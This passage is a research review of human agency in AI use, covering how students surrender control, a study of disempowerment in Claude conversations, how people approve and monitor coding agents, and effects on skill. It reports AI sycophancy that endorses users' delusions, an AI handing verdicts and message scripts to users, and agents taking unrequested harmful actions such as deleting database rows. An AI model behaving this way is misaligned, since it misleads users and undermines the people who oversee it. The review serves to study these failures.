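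Other students kept control throughout, and some who lost it regained it. Those who kept it often knew the tools already. One, who had worked with them on a placement, reviewed all of the AI's code and could fix it. Those who regained control needed time to learn what they were missing. Halfway through, the teachers relaxed the deadlines, cut some requirements and taught a class on working with AI. One student reported relying on AI less afterwards because the lighter workload left time for research. Students also began editing the AI's plan before it wrote any code, having it work in small steps that they could test, and asking it to explain what it had written.

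Cassee and colleagues describe how surrender can happen, but they did not count the students who surrendered, and they applied the term themselves after the discussions had ended. A weak student might have got lost in the project even without AI, and some students found it pointless anyway. The study's most useful warning is that the survey's rating scales did not detect the surrender, which appeared only in what students said or wrote in their own words. An employer who asks staff to rate how carefully they check AI output may therefore learn very little.

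*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes the same problem in a whole team. In the eighth week of a course Storey taught, one student team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but it turned out that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey, who also worked on the study of the 43 students, calls this loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt". She thinks it stays hidden partly because surrender raises confidence, so a team thinks it understands its system better than it does.

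### Beliefs, values and actions

People can eventually check an AI's passenger forecast by counting the passengers, and its code by running it. They can't check in this way whether a patient's journey to the hospital should count for more than a student's journey to the college. If a planner hands that question to an AI, researchers can't call the answer wrong, so they have to ask whether the judgement is her own.

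*Who's in Charge?* offers a framework for this. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. "Values" here means lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences. A conversation with an AI can move a person in any of these directions:

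| Kind of distortion | What could happen | Most common form in real conversations | In the bus case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user comes to believe something false | The AI agrees with what the user already suspects | The planner thinks the college's students are exaggerating, and the AI tells her she is right |
| Value judgement | The AI's values replace the user's | The AI passes judgement on someone's character | She asks which passengers deserve the bus and adopts the answer |
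| Action | The user acts in a way that doesn't reflect her values | The AI writes a complete script for the user to send | It writes her reply to a resident who missed a hospital appointment, and she sends it unread |

The framework separates the potential for disempowerment from actual disempowerment. A doctor has great influence over what patients believe about their health and which treatments they can get. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but patients are not disempowered if the doctor acts in their interest as they see it. The same is true of the planner's unread reply, which may happen to say what she would have said. Transcripts rarely show what users value or do next, so the researchers mostly measured potential. They counted disempowerment as actual only when the user gave some sign of it, such as expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

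Deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. If the planner accepts the AI's figure for the height of the railway bridge and the figure is right, she loses nothing by deferring. If she accepts its view that frail passengers matter more than young ones, whether she loses anything depends on whether she would still hold that view after thinking about it.

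Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering either. The researchers give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The planner can likewise forget how to total ticket records by hand without harm, but if she forgets that the records leave out people who pay in cash, she sees the city less accurately. On this view, losing a skill matters when the person needed it to perceive the world, judge it or act on her values.

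Disempowerment therefore differs from surrender because it concerns the result of a decision rather than how someone reached it. Suppose the planner copies the AI's recommendation without reading the reasons, and it happens to rest on true facts and match her values. She has surrendered, but the framework doesn't count her as disempowered. She still couldn't tell the council why she chose the route, so on Anscombe's account of intentional action, she has lost some agency. The framework also misses some of what matters in public work. A planner who sees the city accurately, cares most about her own street and sends the bus there counts as fully empowered, even though her passengers need her to serve the council's aims as well as her own.

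Authenticity is also hard to judge when people change their minds. Under the framework, a change is not disempowering just because an AI prompted it. If the AI mentions shift workers who finish at midnight, and the planner decides that the hospital matters more than she had thought, the AI may have pushed her away from her values or helped her apply them, and a reader of the transcript might be unable to tell which.

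### 1.5 million conversations

The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, applied the framework to 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in one week of December 2025. Nobody viewed user data without permission. A small language model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as those about purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

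Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. A chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would, at these rates, have about 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind each day.

The risk varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use, the rate was below 1 per cent. A low overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly asks Claude about her marriage.

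In the worst cases of reality distortion, the AI used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, or that they themselves were prophets. Users usually proposed these beliefs, and most of the conversations escalated as the AI agreed and users made bigger claims. Conversations about values escalated less. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and they rarely objected when the AI gave a verdict instead of helping them work out what they wanted from the relationship.

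The scripts for action were sometimes extremely detailed. In one group of conversations, users spent 50 to 100 or more exchanges asking the AI what to say to a romantic interest. The AI supplied the wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Many users seemed to send each message unchanged and return for the next one.

Some users regretted sending personal messages that the AI had drafted or coached. The study groups together about 50 conversations in which users had sent such messages to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many said soon afterwards that the words had not felt like their own. They made comments such as "it wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their intuition. Several of the messages led to rejection or made a quarrel worse.

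The study found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent of conversations and of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent. People who had adopted a false belief mostly showed no regret, even after it had led them to end a relationship or lose money, because they still believed it. The study found no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the study could detect it only if a user noticed that a judgement wasn't her own and said so in the same conversation.

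For this reason the researchers think the true rates are probably higher. They may be, but with events this rare, mistakes by the rating model could also push the figures up. A model that wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent even if there were no real cases. The researchers found some misclassified cases, including conversations flagged for treating the AI as a master when the user was playing the master. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since confusing "mild" with "moderate" would pass the check but still change the rates by topic. The contrast between relationships and software is large enough to survive such errors, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

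The study also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. About one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. The more severe any of these conditions was, the more often the conversation had potential for disempowerment. This is as expected, but the same model rated both the conditions and the potential for disempowerment from the same transcript, which may have strengthened the link.

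### Why users liked the riskier conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but the researchers can't tell why. People may have begun to confide more, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

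The researchers then tested a preference model, a program developers use to train assistants by scoring replies on how well they fit what people prefer. They wrote 360 test conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from an AI, such as a flat answer to "what should I do?". Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and the researchers picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from a growing number of these. If the preference model had consistently given disempowering replies lower scores, the researchers would have picked fewer of them as the number grew, but the rate barely changed. Although the preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored a disempowering reply above a better one.

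*Who's in Charge?* allows two readings of these results. The first is that a quick rating is a poor guide to what is good for the user. For example, a ready-made message to an ex-partner is a relief when it arrives, but the harm comes later. The second is that many people want to hand some decisions over, and would say so even after reflection.

The study gives some support to the first reading. Users' ratings were well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. One would expect this if users recognised the harm in the first case but not in the second. However, these are mostly different people in different conversations, and those who regret a message may also be angry about how it was received, even if the message was good.

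The second reading fits how persistently users asked for verdicts and instructions. In the conversations with potential for value distortion, nearly all users did so explicitly. It would be odd to treat every such request as a mistake. A man who has rewritten an apology to his sister six times may reasonably want someone else to finish it. But help with the wording is different from having someone else decide whether to apologise, and we can't tell from a thumbs up which of these he wanted.

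Both readings may be true of different users. To find out which applies to whom, researchers could ask the same people again a month later whether they would still hand over the same decision. The planner might give a thumbs up to "choose the hospital, and here is your speech" the night before the council meeting. Her opinion would be more informative after the meeting, when a college student has asked her why and she has had to look at her notes.

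Companies that train assistants on quick approval rely on the earlier opinion. If many people come to work this way, the effects could also reach beyond individual users, because teams whose output no longer reflects their members' values might outcompete teams whose output still does.

### Making people think before they accept

Designers can add a step that users must complete before accepting an AI's answer. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. A program might ask for the user's own answer first, or make her look at the assumptions behind the AI's answer.

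*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares how people judge AI-written plans and drafts with a step about assumptions, with a "what if" step, and with no step at all. It measures how often people changed their minds about whether the AI's work was ready to use, how accurate their feedback was, and how much mental effort they spent. Counting changes of mind alone would not be enough, because a step that made people doubt good and bad plans equally would take up their time without improving their judgement.

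Another option is to give people feedback on their own thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that such feedback reduced how much people offloaded to an AI assistant while working on fraction problems. Participants also predicted their score on a final test and rated their confidence and effort. Less offloading is good for someone learning fractions, but it would be a mixed result for the planner, because adding up passengers by hand would slow her down without making her think harder about which passengers matter.

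Every step of this kind takes time. Suppose a program makes the planner spend two minutes checking each of 100 AI answers, and she catches 40 per cent of the mistakes. If 20 answers are wrong, she catches 8 and spends 25 minutes for each one. If a better model gets only 5 wrong, she catches 2 and spends 100 minutes for each. As the AI becomes more reliable, the step will feel more pointless and she will be more likely to click through it. Designers would do better to save it for answers that could change the choice of route.

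Asking for the user's own answer first gives her a judgement to compare with the AI's, but as the clinicians showed, people who have committed to an answer may then reject better advice. Questions and a plan beforehand slowed the Excel users down, though they preferred working that way.

Storey recommends a slower practice for software teams, in which developers take code they did not write and explain it to colleagues. The planner could do the same by presenting the case for the hospital line to a colleague, without notes, before she signs it. This would take two people an hour, but it would reveal surrender more reliably than asking her whether she had checked the AI's work, since she may mistakenly believe that she had.

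For questions of value, there are no mistakes to catch, so it matters more that the person thinks about their values first than that they check the AI's answer afterwards. An AI could ask the planner how she would weigh a patient's journey against a student's before it ranks any routes, and then show how the ranking changes if she weighs them differently. It could ask the man with the apology what he wants his sister to understand. Asking first takes longer than giving a verdict, and users who came for a verdict may rate it lower. It could also be dangerous in an emergency. *Who's in Charge?* says that when someone is in acute crisis, safety should come before empowerment.

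Such a measure is also easy to game. The model that graded replies in the preference test sometimes gave identical advice different grades because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A company could easily add that phrase to every answer, but the planner would still send the speech as written.

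## Supervising delegated work: approvals, monitoring and intervention

When an agent does the planner's analysis, her job becomes supervising the agent. She can do this at several points, and she learns something different at each.

| Where she supervises | What she sees | What she could catch | What she could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | The agent's permissions | A whole class of actions, such as any email to residents | A bad choice within the limits |
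| Approving steps | One action at a time | A command that deletes the ticket records | A wrong approach made up of harmless steps |
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A plan that leaves out the college | A mistake in carrying out a sound plan |
| Watching and interrupting | Work in progress | An agent that is stuck or has drifted off the task | Whatever happens while she looks away |
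| Inspecting the result | The finished case | A total that doesn't add up | Passengers the data left out |

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples from industrial plants and aircraft to describe how supervising automation affects people. When designers regard operators as unreliable, they automate as much as they can and leave the operators the rest, as in Licklider's "humanly extended machines". The operators then have to monitor whether the machine is working and take over when it isn't.

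Taking over is harder than running the plant by hand used to be. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may no longer be good at manual control. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to see how the process was behaving, but an operator who has to respond quickly to a fault has very little information to act on. She also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over.

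Monitoring is no easier, since vigilance studies found that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

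Bainbridge observed that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't verify its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and computers that decide by methods and at a speed people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

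Software agents are in some ways easier to supervise than industrial plants. The supervisor can usually pause an agent while she thinks, and she can often undo what it did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents also send frequent requests, so the supervisor isn't left watching a display on which nothing happens. But nearly all of those requests are harmless, so she still has to notice the rare dangerous one among many dull ones.

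### How people supervise agents in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits for their agents, planned with them and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched an agent as it worked, perhaps because they tended to assign small tasks that finished quickly. Stepping in partway could also be futile. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

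In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 69 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52 per cent said they checked the work at the end. About 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, while 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own care, so more than 34 per cent may have become less careful.

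Anthropic's February study used records of Claude Code use. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude take every action without their approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to around 9 per cent. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

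Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise Claude. On this reading, new users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, which makes their supervision less frequent but better targeted.

The figures are also consistent with people tiring of approval requests, switching them off and paying less attention. Someone who approves each action can object by refusing one. Once she turns approvals off, she can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if she objected no more often. Not every interruption corrects a mistake, either. Users interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they had enough help to carry on alone in 7 per cent. The Decoder's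 *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interrupting. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so this isn't necessarily neglect.

Anthropic offers two further explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and Claude Code's default settings had everyone start by approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the beginning. The study didn't measure whether experienced users interrupt when Claude is going wrong, which researchers would need to know to choose between these explanations.

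A survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, gives the second reading some support. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and didn't compensate with more safeguards. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

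Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some of these approvals may be sensible, since an agent confined to a disposable copy of a project can do little harm.

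The same developers did monitor the direction of the work. They most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent intervened over a risky command. Both readings of the February data may therefore be partly right, because with experience people may get better at noticing that an agent is solving the wrong problem while they stop looking at its individual actions.

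Agents can also pause to ask their supervisors questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These questions help an inattentive supervisor, but only with problems the agent recognises.

### The planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. Until then, Claude had asked users before running commands or modifying files. In auto mode, an automated check reviews Claude's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic defended the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for single actions. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent and attributed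 this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are fatigued. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. To find out whether reviewers notice dangerous requests, someone has to know which ones are dangerous.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research company. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The full breakdown follows from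 the counts that Anthropic gives:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for the testers to recognise too. A person who reviews what the check has let through may therefore be an even weaker safeguard than one would expect from the 13.6 per cent figure.

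Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more requests. Fatigue is probably the cause, but unless Anthropic placed the commands at random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to developers in general. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product that lets Claude work longer without a person. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted database would not have hurt them, and a developer protecting two years of her own work might check commands more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which most people at work can forget. The catch rates also leave out how many safe commands each side would have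 stopped, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything. The experiment is strong evidence that people can approve obvious dangers in large numbers, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so at work.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions points the same way but is harder to interpret. It covered sessions from May and June that the company's safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

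People did better in an experiment unconnected with any AI company. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who approved or refused each action individually blocked about 60 per cent of the seven.

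The two experiments differ in ways that may explain the gap. Yan's participants saw 18 requests in plain language, more than a third of them unwanted. Anthropic's testers saw dozens of requests in technical language, only one of them bad, which is closer to the rare signal that Bainbridge thought people would miss. The language could matter a great deal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents had mishandled files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the request had shown the user a command but not what it would do to the files. If the planner sees only the name of a script, she can't tell whether to approve it.

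Another of Yan's groups wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, and when the assistant asked about unwanted actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so a supervisor's sense of control is weak evidence of how many unwanted actions she blocks.

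### Reviewing steps and reviewing plans

Claude Code users who approved nearly every action rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. This doesn't necessarily mean that plan review works and step review doesn't.

The comparison can't support that, because people reject plans for reasons other than errors, such as preferring another approach. The planner might reject a sound plan because she would rather start with the hospital's figures than the college's. A rejected command is more likely to be mistaken or dangerous. To compare the two, researchers would have to plant errors in plans, as Anthropic planted a command, and count how many users found them. The 39 per cent does show that people engage with plans enough to object, and a reviewer has to engage with a plan before she can catch an error in it.

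A user who approves a high-level plan also can't catch a low-level error in carrying it out, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes. If the plan reads "compare ridership on both routes" and the agent then pulls the college's figures for August, when the students are away, the comparison is worthless even though the plan was right. Several of the developers in the interviews treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, and so checked it instead of the work. Users may also misread the plan they are approving. In a small study for *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents through their plans, users struggled to understand proposed plans accurately.

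A refusal can also be ambiguous. If the planner stops the agent from emailing the bus company, she may object only to that email or to involving the company at all. An agent that assumes she objects only to the email will look for another way to contact the company. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users say which they mean. Approvals can be ambiguous too, since a user who has said yes twenty times may be tired of answering and have no settled preference.

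The agent can stop for checks at a few points between the plan and the result. Suppose the planner's agent works through 12 steps of five minutes each, and a mistake at any step means redoing that step and any completed after it. If she checks only at the end, a mistake leads to an average of 32.5 minutes of repeated work. If she also checks after the fourth and eighth steps, the average falls to 12.5 minutes. If each extra check takes two minutes, the two checks save time on average whenever the chance of one such mistake is above 20 per cent, assuming she notices the mistake when she looks. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested intermediate checks with 48 people and found that the checks cut completion time by about 14 per cent and that 81 per cent of participants preferred them.

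### When inspection looks thorough

People can miss defects when they inspect an agent's finished work, although this seems the safest way to supervise because all the work is there to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects, which produce no error message. They ran tests and looked through the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the fault. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

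The planner could likewise check every sum in the agent's spreadsheet, find them all correct, and feel that she had reviewed it properly. Only a count at the stop would reveal that the spreadsheet omits passengers who paid cash. An employer who measures supervision by hours spent or checks completed would still rate her highly.

The volume of work to review makes this worse. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Although 83 per cent said agents had reduced their workload, 63 per cent found at least half of the ten supervision activities in the survey very or extremely demanding. The planner can still correct a forecast after inspecting it, but inspection comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a letter to the residents.

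### Where to put the human check

Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee human control. If developers at work behaved like Anthropic's testers, they would approve about 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands. The approval step would do little to prevent harm, but the record of each approval would make it easy to blame the person who clicked. Managers and regulators might also count the step as a safeguard and see no need for another.

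In its February study, Anthropic argued against requiring a person to approve every action, saying this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from that conclusion, but the evidence supports it. Anthropic proposed instead that people be able to monitor effectively and intervene. This is a better goal but harder to enforce, because an inspector can more easily check that an approval button exists than that a supervisor is paying attention.

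*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that reducing supervision moves checking to other points rather than removing it. The paper recommends concentrating human attention before consequential or hard-to-reverse changes, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. The planner's agent could read a copy of the ticket records without asking, but it would stop before writing to residents and before setting the criteria for comparing routes. The second stop is easy to overlook because the agent can technically redo the comparison, but nobody will ask it to once the council has voted.

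Some products already sort actions this way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is a reason to keep these periods of watching short.

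Asking for approval less often should leave people more attention for each request, but Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session. The remaining requests therefore also have to be easier to judge. The planner can judge "Send this letter to 2,300 households; you can't undo this" more easily than the name of a script. She also needs options besides approving or refusing, such as editing the letter, pausing the agent or withdrawing its access to her email.

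An automated check can handle the routine cases and, according to Anthropic's figures, would do so better than tired people. But the planner would then see only the rare cases the check passed on to her, and she would have little recent practice at judging them. Someone would also still have to notice when the check was wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

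An organisation could plant faults to find out whether its supervisors catch any, as Anthropic did. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate during real work, because operators would stop trusting it. Practice sessions avoid this problem. The city could take last year's bus project, add a few known mistakes to the agent's requests and plans, and see which ones the planner stops.

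## Answers, hints or feedback: what happens to the person's own skill

The planner can stop a planted mistake only if she knows enough about buses to recognise it. She learned to estimate demand before she had an AI, so she could lose that skill if she stops using it. A trainee who joins the office this year might never learn it, because the AI can provide a good estimate on the trainee's first day.

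### Performance and learning

Performance is how well someone does a task during practice, with whatever help is available, while learning is the change in skill that remains after a delay and in new conditions. The trainee may produce an excellent estimate with the AI on Monday but be unable to do so without it on Friday. Conversely, people who struggle during practice sometimes remember more of what they practiced.

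Psychologists call struggle that helps people learn a "desirable difficulty". Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains that recalling a method, checking whether it is working and correcting one's own errors make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer. Suppose the trainee's estimate for a stop is twice the number of passengers the driver counted. To find out why, she has to remember how the method works and trace the step that went wrong. An AI that corrects the estimate saves her twenty minutes but does the part of the exercise she would have learned from. Some effort, such as retyping ticket records, is tiring but teaches her nothing about demand.

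To measure learning, researchers therefore have to test people without the AI. Fan writes the change in a person's skill as Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀, where *K*₀ and *K*₁ are what she can do unaided before and after a period of AI use. A good test also comes after a delay and includes new problems, so she can't pass by remembering old answers.

### The help a system gives and the thinking a person does

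A system can be set up to give finished answers, hints, or feedback on the person's own attempt. Fan distinguishes the form of help the system is assigned to give from how much of the planning, answering, checking, and correcting the person actually does. The form of help influences that share of the thinking but doesn't determine it. The trainee could ask a hint-giving tutor for one hint after another until they add up to the answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* notes that learners who did this with older tutoring software tended to learn less. She could also make her own estimate first and use an answer-giving chatbot only to check it.

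If a well-run trial randomly assigns people to get hints or answers and the hints group later does better, that shows the form of help made the difference. Hints plausibly work by leaving more of the thinking to the learner, but researchers can't directly assign how much someone thinks, and none of the trials in Fan's review randomised it.

### Trials that varied the form of help

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, in which nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school practised mathematics with different kinds of help in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, the trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. One group used only textbooks and notes. Another had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, and a third had the same model with instructions to protect learning by giving hints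 instead of solutions.

Students with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those who worked from their textbooks without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without AI. Students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably different from the textbook group's. Bastani and colleagues say that the tutor's safeguards "largely mitigated" the harm, rather than removed it. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly misjudged what the students had learned.

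The two tools used the same model, so the difference came from how the researchers set it up. Any company that runs a chatbot could make a similar change. An AI can also write useful help for learners. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who got no help. But getting no help is an easier standard to beat than the one in the Turkish classrooms, where students had textbooks and notes.

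Teachers can also supervise the help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which an AI tutor, LearnLM, drafted messages to students, and human tutors checked them. The tutors approved the vast majority without edits. Their approval shows that they found the messages acceptable, but measuring longer-term learning will take a different approach, according to the paper.

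The person can also do the whole task while the AI only evaluates it. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested plans in Excel) in which 968 adults practised empathic communication, such as responding to someone in distress. The AI assessed their attempts and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities the researchers measured. If scores follow a bell curve, that improvement would take an average person past about 84 per cent of people who had started at the same level. The result shows that an AI can improve a person's skill considerably while leaving all the practice to them. It doesn't show that feedback is better than hints, because Bastani and colleagues taught a different skill to different people.

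Leaving more to the learner doesn't always help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan also describes, some students got feedback that told them what to change, some got only prompts to reflect on their work, and some got a mixture. The odds of revising were about three times as high with direct feedback as with prompts alone, and the mixture led to the most revision. Novices often couldn't turn a reflective prompt into a change. A trainee who has never estimated demand may not know what to do with "How confident are you in your assumptions?", but "You have counted only weekday passengers" gives her somewhere to start. However, the trial measured whether students revised their work, not what they could do later without the feedback.

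Deducting points for help is another way to leave more of the work to the learner. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to solve puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone at first, then had a 20-minute session in which two of the three groups could request help, and finally worked alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object, and participants lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other.

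Between the first and last sessions, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order is consistent with cheap help reducing learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the cheap-help group and the group without AI passed only a lenient statistical test. All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for the group without AI.

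### Trials that gave people an AI and let them choose how to use it

At work, most people get an ordinary assistant and decide what to ask it. To study this, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior and had all used Python weekly for at least a year. They completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

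The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it 67 per cent, according to research done at Anthropic. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower, not "17 per cent lower" as news reports often say. The AI group also saved very little time, finishing in about 23 minutes instead of 25, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. This is worrying for supervision, because someone who delegates coding to an agent needs that skill more than the ability to write the code.

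*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online. Some practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others practised alone. The researchers had given GPT-5 the correct solutions. They then removed the AI without warning and immediately gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The effect size *d*, like Hedges' *g*, is measured in standard deviations.

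| Task | People analysed | Solved: practised with AI | Solved: practised alone | *d* | Skipped: with AI / alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

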